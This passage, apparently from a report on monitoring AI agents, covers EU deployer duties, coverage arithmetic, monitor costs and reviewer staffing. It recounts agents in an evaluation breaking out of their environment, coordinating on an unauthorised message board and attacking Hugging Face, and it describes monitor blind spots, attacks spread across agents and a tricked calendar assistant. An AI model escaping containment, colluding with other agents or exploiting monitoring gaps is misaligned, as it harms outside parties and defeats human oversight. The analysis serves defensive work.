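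### What EU law asks of deployers

Some deployers will have a legal duty to monitor their agents. The EU's AI Act puts obligations on deployers of "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would probably qualify, but one that files hotel receipts is unlikely to.

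The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The "provider" in this article is the company that puts the AI system on the market. For purchased software, that is usually the vendor, not the developer of the underlying model.

| Duty | What the Act requires | What a monitor in the harness can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Assign it to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need | Alerts and traces for those people to review |
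| Monitoring | Monitor the system's operation on the basis of the provider's instructions for use | A continuous check on what the agent does |
| Suspension | If there is reason to think the system presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay | A way to pause one agent |
| Serious incidents | Inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | A record of what happened |
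| Logs | Keep the system's automatic logs, where the deployer controls them, for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise | The trace, if the deployer stores it |

An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

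The article doesn't specify where in the system monitoring must happen, so a deployer could meet part of the duty with a gateway. Relying on the model provider's records for the logs would be unwise, because even Anthropic's 30-day rule falls far short of six months. The phrase about control matters a great deal for purchased software, because the firm may have little to keep if the vendor holds the logs and the contract gives the firm no access.

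Software alone can't fulfil the duty of human oversight. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to treat an organisational chart as enough. It would look for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for intervention, a route for escalating problems and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It also finds that many mid-sized companies have a record-keeping policy but can't prove that it covers the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

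The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the example firm introduces a recruitment agent in 2026 and makes no significant changes to its design, the Act may never require the firm to monitor it.

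## How much agent activity does each placement cover?

A monitor in the harness usually judges an agent's actions better than a gateway can, but the firm has to install one in each deployment, while its gateway already carries the traffic of 320 agents. To compare the two, the firm needs to know how much harm each monitor observes and how much of that harm it recognises. Coverage combines both. Divide the firm's activity into routes, such as the gateway, purchased software and staff computers. For each route, multiply the share of all harmful actions that take it by the share of those that a monitor detects, then add up the results:

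coverage = sum over all routes of (share of harmful actions on the route × detection rate on the route)

A route without a monitor has a detection rate of zero and adds nothing, however good the monitors on the other routes are.

### The gateway and the harness monitors

Suppose harmful actions are spread evenly over the firm's traffic, so 80% of them pass through the gateway. If the gateway's monitor detects 70% of those, its coverage is 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%. All the rates in this example are invented.

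Now suppose the firm puts monitors in the harnesses of agents that take 60% of its actions, all of them behind the gateway. These monitors have more context and detect 90% of the harm they observe. Their coverage is 0.60 × 0.90, or 54%, which is about the same as the gateway's, although the gateway monitors more agents and detects a smaller share of the harm.

If the firm uses both, 60% of harmful actions pass two monitors and another 20% pass only the gateway's. The total depends on how often the gateway catches what the harness monitors miss:

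- If the two miss things independently, only 3% of the harm on the first group of agents gets past both (30% × 10%). Coverage is 0.60 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.70, or about 72%.
- If the gateway catches nothing that the harness monitors miss, coverage is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.70, or 68%.
- If it catches everything they miss, coverage is 74%.

Two monitors built on the same AI model, or working from the same list of forbidden actions, will probably miss many of the same actions, which would put their combined coverage nearer 68%. But the whole range is only six points wide, while the routes that neither monitor observes reduce coverage by 20 points, so improving either monitor can't raise coverage above 80%.

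### When harm moves to the unseen routes

Harm is unlikely to be spread so evenly. People who intend harm have a reason to prefer an unmonitored agent, and an agent that nobody has reviewed is more likely to have excessive permissions by accident. Suppose the purchased software and staff computers still carry 20% of the firm's traffic but account for half of its harmful actions.

| Arrangement | Coverage if harm is spread evenly | Coverage if half the harm is on the unseen routes |
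|---|---|---|
| Gateway only | 56% | 35% |
| Harness monitors only | 54% | 34% |
| Both, with independent misses | 72% | 45% |
| Both, if the gateway catches nothing the others miss | 68% | 43% |
| Perfect detection on every route now observed | 80% | 50% |

The firm would have trouble noticing this change. Its gateway still detects 70% of the harmful actions that pass through it, so any test of the gateway would give the same result. For every 100 harmful actions, the number of correct alerts falls from 56 to 35, which on a dashboard would look as if the agents were behaving better.

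How harm is distributed also affects what the firm should fix first. If harm is spread evenly, raising the gateway's detection rate from 70% to 80% adds eight percentage points of coverage, while routing the staff computers' traffic through the gateway adds 3.5. If half the harm is on the unseen routes, divided between them in proportion to their traffic, improving detection adds five points and rerouting the staff computers' traffic adds almost nine.

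Coverage at a model API is less sensitive to this kind of shift. Suppose that 10,000 of the 50,000 daily actions on staff computers come from open-weight models running on laptops, and that everything else at the firm uses hosted models. Together, the model providers then receive data on 99% of the firm's actions. They know less about the firm's business, so suppose they detect 40% of the harm in that data. Their coverage is about 40% if harm is spread evenly and 39% if half of it is on routes the gateway can't observe. The gateway's coverage is 56% in the first case and 35% in the second. If three-quarters of the harm were on those routes, the gateway's coverage would be 17.5%, less than half the model providers'.

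### How many agents depend on a few model providers?

The 99% is an assumption about one invented firm. For real agents, a starting point is the AI Agent Index, in which nearly all of the 30 products rely on three model families. Staufer and colleagues found that, apart from the companies behind those families, only Chinese developers run proprietary models. Nine of the products let customers choose among model providers, which could split one product's traffic among several companies.

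These are counts of products, so a product with a few thousand users has the same weight as ChatGPT. The index also covers only public, general-purpose products that can be used without software engineering and that have either a large audience or a prominent or highly valued developer. This leaves out agents that companies build for their own use, specialised agents and the frameworks that engineers use to build agents. Open-weight models and private hardware are probably more common in those categories. The index is therefore good evidence that a few model providers could monitor most of the best-known products at the end of 2025, but it can't show what share of all agent activity reaches those providers.

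Twenty of the 30 products in the index support MCP, so a tool gateway could carry at least some of their calls, although vendors often promote their own connectors instead. Monitoring by the vendor is patchier. Ten products give users a detailed record of an agent's actions and reasoning, while 12 offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit. For many of the enterprise products, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether anyone can monitor individual runs. A firm that buys such a product may depend on the model provider to notice harm inside it.

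### Agents on open-weight models

When users run an open-weight model themselves, their requests don't go through a model provider's API, so the provider can't monitor them. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Providers of closed models can therefore monitor the use of the newest capabilities at first, but open-weight models soon offer the same capabilities without that monitoring. OpenAI predicts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon have hacking skills comparable to those its own models showed in July.

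Many self-run agents will be hosted by a cloud provider that can identify the customer, even if it can't read the agent's work. Chan and colleagues note that businesses rent computing by default and that large providers have economies of scale. A short lag in capability therefore doesn't mean that most agents will move to private hardware.

For an agent running on a laptop, the only remaining place for oversight is the tools it calls. Tool providers could require an agent identifier, but this would currently be hard to enforce because an agent can also use a website as a person does. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 products publish stable details that websites can use to verify their traffic, and that six send requests resembling those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically.

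Chan and colleagues think many users would still choose a tool's API because it is more convenient than having an agent click through web pages. If so, requiring identifiers for API access would cover much ordinary activity, including activity by agents running on open-weight models. It would cover less of the activity of people willing to accept some inconvenience to avoid identification.

### Do small gaps compound?

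Even 99% may be too little for an agent that takes thousands of actions, according to McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*. He supposes that each action has an independent 1% chance of falling outside what a monitor observes. The chance that at least one of *n* actions goes unobserved is then:

1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

This is 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. McCann concludes that such a monitor is "structurally inadequate" for agents.

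The arithmetic is correct, but it counts every unobserved action, and most actions are harmless. The problem McCann describes is small for a single task but serious for a large organisation. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has only about a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful unobserved. Across the example firm's 1,000,000 daily actions, the chance of at least one unobserved harmful action is 63% a day.

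Many kinds of harm also take several steps, and a monitor needs to catch only one of them to raise an alarm. If it detects each step with probability *d*, its chance of detecting at least one of *k* steps is:

1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If a monitor has an independent 30% chance of flagging each of five steps, it has an 83% chance of flagging at least one. A mediocre monitor can thus be fairly effective against a long intrusion but poor at catching a single damaging email. The alert also has to come before the damage. If the real damage happens at the third step, only the first two steps can give advance warning, and the chance of an alert on at least one of them is 51%.

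Both formulas assume that an agent's steps are independent, but they often aren't because they tend to follow the same route. Suppose 80% of harmful tasks run entirely through the firm's gateway and the rest never touch it. If the gateway has a 30% chance of detecting each step that passes through it, it catches about 67% of five-step tasks. If each step instead had its own 80% chance of passing through the gateway, it would catch 75%. With 20 steps, the gateway would catch almost every task in the second case but no more than 80% in the first. Extra steps don't help on a route without a monitor, and they add little if the monitor can't detect that kind of harm.

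McCann would close the gap by designing agents so that their code could only request actions, and a single checkpoint would carry out or refuse every request. He acknowledges that most existing agent frameworks would have to be rebuilt for this. The checkpoint would also enforce whatever policy it was given, even a bad one. In the example, his design would raise visibility to 100%, but coverage would still depend on recognising harm, so a checkpoint that did this as well as the firm's gateway monitor would reach 70% coverage.

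### Patterns that appear only in pooled records

Some harm is hard to recognise from a single agent's trace, even a complete one. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives an example with 45 agents, each of which raises an alarm if more than 3% of its activity breaks a rule. Twenty accounts make five forbidden attempts each, spread across all the agents. Each agent receives two or three of the 100 attempts, about 1% of its activity, so no alarm goes off.

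Adding up the agents' figures doesn't solve the problem, because the rate for the whole group is also only 1.11%. Sorting the records by account shows that the same 20 accounts are making repeated attempts. If an ordinary account makes 20 requests, each with a 1% chance of accidentally breaking a rule, the chance that it breaks the rule five or more times is less than one in 700,000. The repeated attempts are therefore strong evidence against each account, even though they look like background noise in each agent's records.

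The scenario shows that a monitor on many agents' traffic needs a way to connect their records. The firm's gateway could find this pattern if each employee had a separate login, but not if everybody shared one access token. A model provider could find it among accounts it can distinguish. If the attempts came through a vendor's product, they might all appear under the vendor's account. The scenario is an illustration from a threat-modelling exercise done partly with AI, and doesn't show how common such cases are.

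Other patterns require linking agents' activity in a different way. To detect collusion, Chan and colleagues suggest recording which agents interact and checking whether their prices move together. They also note that a user can start a new agent with an old one's memory to continue the same work. An investigator who treats the two as unrelated may find nothing wrong with either, so the logs would need to show that the second continued the first.

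### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with a researcher from Redwood Research, helped establish the scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

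OpenAI's monitors covered its internal coding agents and many of its most advanced training runs, but not these evaluations. OpenAI had also switched off its customer safeguards because the evaluations were meant to measure what the models could do without them.

The agents' activity was not entirely invisible, though. As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts, there were several earlier signs:

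| Date in 2026 | Who or what noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team observed an agent using a message board, and agents with forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response remained unaware of the message board's existence |
| 27 June | A cybersecurity tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | On-call staff traced it to an evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
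| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring systems raised an alert after an internal service failed | Security staff found a serious compromise and added protections, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems | It contained and disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A cybersecurity tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving internal credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

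The main intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July, so the alert that led OpenAI to it came about a week late. Hugging Face, the victim, had noticed first, and it disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI did, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI had even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

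Neither company could explain the incident from its own records alone. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but at first saw no reason to connect them with Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the link when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its response to the incident, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server.

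The coverage formula also doesn't account for how people respond to alerts. With the 27 June warning, a tool detected the activity and people investigated it, but they misjudged its importance. If a monitor has 56% coverage and staff act on only half of its correct alerts, they will stop at most 28% of harmful actions.

Still, the missing monitors probably mattered a great deal. OpenAI later tested its current monitoring system on records of the incident and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This evidence is somewhat weaker because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the system's ability to recognise such behaviour, and because METR's review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes. An alert also doesn't guarantee that someone stops the agents, as the June case shows.

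However, the number of agents makes the claim more plausible. If OpenAI had checked a random 5% of the evaluation's traces, the sample would have included traces from about 35 of the 700 attackers. A monitor wouldn't have needed to be very good to notice something in at least one of those traces. When many agents are doing the same thing, checking every workload lightly can be more useful than checking some of them thoroughly.

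The unmonitored workload was also unusually dangerous. In a test OpenAI designed after the incident, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the harness and instructions that customers get. This result is preliminary and comes from one kind of task, but it shows that share of traffic can be a misleading measure of coverage. If 1% of a company's agent activity runs without those protections, and each action there is 100 times as likely to cause harm, that 1% accounts for about half of all the harm. A monitor that detects 90% of the harm in the other 99% of activity would then cover only about 45% of the total harm.

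OpenAI says it aims to extend monitoring beyond what it made compulsory after the incident, to every workload where a model is connected to tools. It is also building software to find and halt evaluations anywhere in the company, and to end them automatically if the people alerted don't respond. Eventually, OpenAI wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

These plans depend on OpenAI knowing what is running. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the family of models behind the attack were shut down. On 29 July, the company found and shut down another version still receiving a small amount of traffic.

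## What does each placement cost in computing and in reviewers' time?

OpenAI wants to monitor every workload that uses tools, and it can spread the expense over a very large business. The example firm has to decide how much monitoring it can afford. Its monitoring costs have four parts, which grow for different reasons.

| Cost | What it grows with | How placement affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Running the monitor | Traffic, and the length of each trace | A model provider can reuse computations the model has already done |
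| Storing traces | Traffic, level of detail and how long the firm keeps them | A tool gateway stores less than a model gateway, because it has less to record |
| Engineering | Number of deployments | One gateway serves many deployments, while each harness needs its own monitor |
| Reviewing alerts | Traffic, the false-alarm rate and the number of separate review teams | Reviewers close to a deployment have more context but can't share work |

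A compute provider that takes only power readings avoids most of these costs, because it never tries to judge a single action.

### A cheap screen and an expensive check

The computing bill depends mainly on how much traffic an expensive model has to read. Many monitors, like OpenAI's, therefore use a cheap screen on everything and a more capable model only on what the screen flags. With two stages, the cost is:

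*c* = *c*<sub>1</sub> + *p* × *c*<sub>2</sub>

Here *c*<sub>1</sub> is the cost of screening all the traffic, *p* is the share that the screen flags, and *c*<sub>2</sub> is the cost of running the full check on all the traffic. Suppose the screen costs 1% as much as running the agents, the full check on all the traffic costs 20% as much, and the screen flags 5% of the traffic. The two stages together then cost 1% + 5% × 20%, or 2% as much as running the agents, compared with 20% for running the full check on everything.

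*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which applies the same formula to reviewing agents' work, adds that a screen saves money whenever *c*<sub>1</sub> is less than (1 − *p*) × *c*<sub>2</sub>. In the example, the screen must cost less than 19% of *c*<sub>2</sub>. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the idea to 2001 work on detecting objects in images, where a first layer that used little computation rejected the vast majority of negative examples.

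Since harmful actions are rare, *p* depends almost entirely on how often the screen flags harmless ones. *StepShield* (2026) used simple rules as the screen and an AI model as the check. The rules settled 74.2% of agents' steps and sent the other 25.8% to the model. When the share of misbehaving agents rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps sent to the model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. A wave of attacks is therefore unlikely to raise the cost much, but a new deployment whose ordinary work looks suspicious could. *StepShield* treats its rules as free, so it saves 74.2% of the cost of checking every step. If checking every step would cost 20% of inference, as in the example, the firm would pay about 5%.

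The saving reduces detection, because the full check never receives the harmful actions that the screen misses. If the screen flags 90% of harmful actions and the full check confirms 90% of those, the system detects 81%. Developers usually respond by making the screen oversensitive, which raises *p* and reduces the saving.

### How Anthropic cut its overhead from 23% to 1%

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the cost of such a system. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, and used it to generate synthetic examples for training two classifiers. One read the user's input, and the other read the model's output as it appeared and could stop it partway. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of inference and raised the refusal rate on real traffic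 by 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, redesigned the system in three steps:

1. They replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the output together with the input. It withstood attacks better but cost 50% more.
2. They put a screen in front of it, about a third as expensive as the main classifier, which passed on roughly 10% of traffic. With newer models and more efficient software, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.
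3. They replaced the screen with an activation probe, which adds almost nothing to the cost because the model produces the internal activity anyway. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic. This cut the cost by a further factor of eight.

The formula explains the third step. If the screen uses a third as much compute as the main classifier and *p* is 10%, the screen accounts for 77% of the total, the same figure Cunningham and colleagues report. Passing on even less traffic would have saved little, so they needed a screen that used less compute.

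Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a final system that uses 3.5% of the computing of the earlier generation. It puts the system's computing overhead at roughly 1% if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifier would add a smaller percentage to a model that uses more computing.

The improvement in refusals is less certain. The new system flagged 0.05% of queries during a month-long trial on live traffic, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier system refused 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

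These classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were not built for agents in general, so there is no reason to expect them to flag an agent that changes a supplier's bank details. The 1% figure therefore shows how much computing a good design can save on a narrow task, but it isn't an estimate of the computing needed to monitor agents.

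The part of the design that needs the least computing also depends on where the monitor runs. Only the party running the model can read its internal activity, so the example firm can't put a probe in its gateway or harnesses while it uses hosted models. It would need rules like *StepShield*'s or a separate small model. Anthropic estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raises inference costs by about 25%.

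Google's experience with probes seems similar, although the published numbers are harder to interpret. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Google's probe passes about 8% of traffic to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and that the combination outperforms Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. If the exchanges passed on were of average length, the cost would be at least 8% of Flash's, or about a twelfth, so the 8% and the one-fiftieth may come from different settings.

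### Why agents cost more

OpenAI estimates that monitoring its own agents takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. Probes do the first screening, but the figure is still this high partly because the system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, a much broader task than Anthropic's classifiers have. When OpenAI extended monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, it again mentioned a "significant compute cost". Partnership on AI's 2025 report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

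Agents also produce long traces, and a monitor may have to read the same text many times. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that if a monitor rereads the whole trace at every step, the amount of text it reads grows with the square of the number of messages. For a trace of 100 messages of 500 tokens each, reading each message once takes 50,000 tokens, while rereading the whole trace after each new message takes about 2.5 million. With ten times as many messages, reading each one once would take ten times as many tokens, and rereading the trace each time would take about a hundred times as many.

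The firm could reduce this cost in several ways:

- **Check less often.** A monitor that rereads the trace after every tenth message would need 275,000 tokens in the example. It would also find some problems later.
- **Reuse earlier work.** Model providers can cache text that a model has already processed, which makes rereading it cheaper.
- **Use a smaller model.** Pramod and colleagues tested monitors of different sizes using AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful trace above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When users split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, monitors that followed the whole trace scored at least 0.90 even with 2 billion parameters. On prompt injection, the better of the two designs fell from 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with 2 billion.
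- **Read less of the trace.** The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results.

A monitor can work better when it reads less. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, adding back the omitted text made the classifier worse at recognising actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic thinks that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to justify its actions.

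Auto mode also shows how a second stage affects detection when the monitor judges agents' actions. The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and tends to block. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same text and reasons before deciding.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed, out of 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
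| Harmful actions missed, out of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

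A deployer may not pay for such a monitor directly, though someone still has to pay for the computing. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging individual and team customers for auto mode's extra tokens, which made that harness monitor cheaper for them.

### Storing the traces

Storage is probably the smallest of the four costs. Assuming each of the firm's actions produces 10 kilobytes of text, the firm generates 10 gigabytes a day. Keeping these records for six months, as EU law requires of deployers of high-risk systems, takes about 1.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

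The total can be much larger if a model gateway saves every request in full, because harnesses such as Codex resend the conversation so far each time. With 100 actions in each trace, the gateway would store roughly 50 times as much text, or about 90 terabytes over six months. Saving only what is new in each request avoids this.

Srikumar and Nguyen are less optimistic, arguing that it becomes impractical for a bank to retain and process every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents. The disagreement may be mostly about processing. Storage is cheap, but the bank also has to remove personal data, control access, make the traces searchable and obtain records that other companies hold. They recommend recording only meaningful events, at the right level of detail. This reduces storage and processing, but an investigator can't later recover a step that nobody recorded.

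### A thousand false alarms a day

Reviewers are likely to be the example firm's largest cost. Suppose 10 of its 1,000,000 daily actions are harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Every day it produces 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 112 is real. At ten minutes each, the alerts take about 168 hours to review, which is a day's work for 21 people. If the agents run all week and reviewers work five days out of seven, the firm has to employ about 30.

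The assumed false-alarm rate is a reasonable one. It lies between the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged and the 0.4% of harmless actions that auto mode blocks. Small changes in the rate have a large effect on staffing:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Hours of review | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 668 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 168 | 21 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 85 | 11 |
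| 0.01% | 100 | 18 | 2 |

The table assumes that detection stays at 90%, but detection usually falls as a monitor is made less sensitive. Pramod and colleagues observe that, in practice, an organisation starts with the number of alerts it can review and sets the monitor's threshold accordingly. If the firm has only five reviewers on duty, it can handle 240 alerts a day and has to accept whatever detection rate the monitor achieves at a false-alarm rate of about 0.023%. Some monitors can't be adjusted that far. One design that Pramod and colleagues tried gave its highest possible score to about a quarter of harmless traces, so no threshold could bring its false-alarm rate below that level.

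Buyers also need to check whether a false-alarm rate refers to actions or to whole traces. If the firm's traces contain 100 actions each, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of actions will flag about 9.5% of harmless traces. The 10% limit in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark applies to whole traces, so it would produce about the same number of alerts as the firm's 0.1%.

A model provider with a thousand customers like the example firm would need 21,000 reviewers at the same false-alarm rate. It would have to use automated investigators for most cases, or set the threshold so high that only strong evidence reaches a person. The new arrangements for customer-held data move much of the reviewing, and its cost, to the customer.

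### What Snowflake's reviewers found

Few companies publish what happens when people review alerts about agents. Snowflake, a data company that is building a detector of dangerous activity into its gateway product, tested the detector on a sample of its own internal data. Its staff reviewed 610 sessions that the detector had flagged:

- 21 were confirmed detections.
- 2 were possible detections.
- 26 needed more context.
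- 561 were authorised engineering or security work.

About one flagged session in 29 was therefore a confirmed detection, or one in 12 if all the unresolved cases turned out to be real. That is better than the one in 112 at the example firm, but the comparison is loose because Snowflake counted sessions instead of actions, and nobody outside the company knows how common harmful sessions were in its data. The review also doesn't show how many harmful sessions the detector missed, and Snowflake says the figures don't measure accuracy in production.

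Most of the false alarms came from work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context. Its reviewers examined the original request, the agent's actions, evidence of authorisation and the outcome. At ten minutes per session, the review would have taken about 102 hours, or nearly five hours for each confirmed case, and ten minutes may be too little to check all of that.

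A much lighter workload for reviewers is possible, since OpenAI's internal monitor produces about seven moderate alerts a day. But OpenAI can put several automated stages between the first flag and a person, and those stages use more computing.

### What tired reviewers miss

Reviewers who receive mostly false alarms may stop looking carefully. Srikumar and Nguyen note that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones, and that 71% of security operations centre staff experience burnout.

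Anthropic ran a related test with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code on a coding task. Partway through, it replaced one permission request with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic sells auto mode, so it benefits from this result. The testers were also trying to finish a task in an artificial environment, so a dedicated reviewer with time to read each alert would probably do better. Still, the decline during a session is a warning for the firm. If its reviewers recognised only half of the 9 true alerts among the 1,000 false ones, the effective detection rate would fall from 90% to 45%, and testing the monitor alone would not reveal the drop.

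Sending alerts back to the agent can save reviewers' time. When auto mode blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason and prompts it to find a safer way. A person becomes involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, the firm's agents would have to retry about 4,000 harmless actions a day, but most retries would take no human time. This approach suits an agent that has overreached by mistake, but not a user who keeps asking for something harmful.

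### When a monitor in each harness pays for itself

Engineering work grows with the number of deployments, while reviewing work grows with traffic. A monitor in the harness is therefore most likely to be worth the effort in a busy deployment.

At the rates above, the 800,000 daily actions behind the firm's gateway need about 17 reviewers. If monitors in the harnesses, with access to each agent's assigned task, halved the false alarms, the firm would need only eight or nine. At 220 working days a year, that would save over 1,800 days of work annually. If those actions come from 40 deployments and each takes 20 days to equip, installation would take 800 days of work, plus the time needed to keep the descriptions of permitted work up to date. The monitors would save more time than they take within the first year.

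If the same traffic came from 400 small deployments, installation would take 8,000 days, and the firm would need more than four years to recover that time. Better context may prevent more or fewer than half of the false alarms, and nobody appears to have published a measurement. But the comparison helps explain why a gateway is attractive to a company with hundreds of rarely used agents, even if the gateway's monitor makes more mistakes.

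### One pooled team or fifty small ones

The location of the reviewers can matter as much as the location of the monitor. If each deployment reviews its own alerts, some teams will be idle while others have a backlog. A common rule of thumb from queueing theory estimates how many people a team needs to keep waits short:

staff = load + √load

The load is the average number of reviewers who would be busy if every alert received attention immediately. A team that receives 24 alerts an hour and spends ten minutes on each has a load of 4. The square root of the load is a margin for busy periods. It grows more slowly than the load because a rush in one place often coincides with a quiet period in another.

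A company much larger than the example firm might have 50 teams, each with a load of 4. Each team needs 4 + 2 people, so the company needs 300. A single team with the same total load of 200 needs 200 + 14, or about 214. Pooling therefore saves about 86 people, or 29%.

Small teams gain even more from pooling. The example firm's 168 hours of daily review give it a load of 21 during an eight-hour shift, so one pooled team needs about 26 people. Divided among 50 deployments, the load is only 0.42 each. The rule gives slightly more than one person per deployment, so the firm would need at least 50 people. Most of them would have little to do, though they could reduce the loss by taking on other work between alerts. The margin also matters less if alerts can wait until the next day.

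Pooling reviewers means losing local knowledge. Someone in the finance department can tell at a glance that the accounts agent is deleting its working files as it does at the end of every month, while a member of a central team may have to find out whom to ask. In the larger company, pooling would stop saving staff if the lost knowledge raised the average time per alert from ten minutes to a little over 14. Such an increase is quite plausible, since Snowflake's results suggest that finding the relevant context is a large part of the work.

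Lost context can also lead to wrong decisions, since a general security analyst may not have the training that reviewers need at the bank Srikumar and Nguyen describe. A pooled team seems best suited to alerts that look much the same everywhere, such as leaked passwords, but it is a poor choice for judgments that require knowing one department's work.

### Monitoring by level of risk

The firm could also avoid many alerts by monitoring some agents more closely than others. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose report had contributors from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities and research institutes, proposes three criteria for deciding how much monitoring an agent needs:

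| Criterion | Calls for more monitoring | Calls for less |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Handles sensitive personal or financial data, or can alter critical systems | Schedules meetings or summarises text |
| Reversibility | Sends money or messages, or deletes data | Works in a test environment |
| Affordances, meaning what the agent's design enables it to do | Chooses its own tools and keeps a memory between sessions | Follows a fixed procedure with predefined tools |

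Firms need to use the criteria together. The calendar assistant that an outsider tricked into emailing salary details had a low-stakes job, but it could send messages that nobody could take back. A firm that ranked its agents by purpose alone would have monitored this assistant lightly.

Srikumar, who is also an author of the Partnership on AI report, and Nguyen say that companies don't need to wait for an industry standard to do this. Microsoft's *Pillar 3* gives similar advice, with separate levels for personal, departmental and mission-critical agents. Auto mode applies the principle to individual actions. Its classifier checks shell commands and requests to outside services, but not file reads or edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and undo those edits.

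Suppose the example firm decides that 5% of its actions are risky, mainly payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It checks all 50,000 of these and a random 1% of the other 950,000. With the same monitor as before, it would have about 60 false alerts a day and need one or two reviewers instead of 21. How much harm it would still detect depends on whether it has identified the right actions:

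- If 8 of the 10 daily harmful actions are among the risky 5%, the firm detects about 72% of the harm, down from 90%.
- If only 3 of them are, it detects about 28%.

The firm may take a long time to learn which case it is in, because a harmful action would enter the 1% sample about once every 50 days in the first case and about once every two weeks in the second.

### What sampling misses

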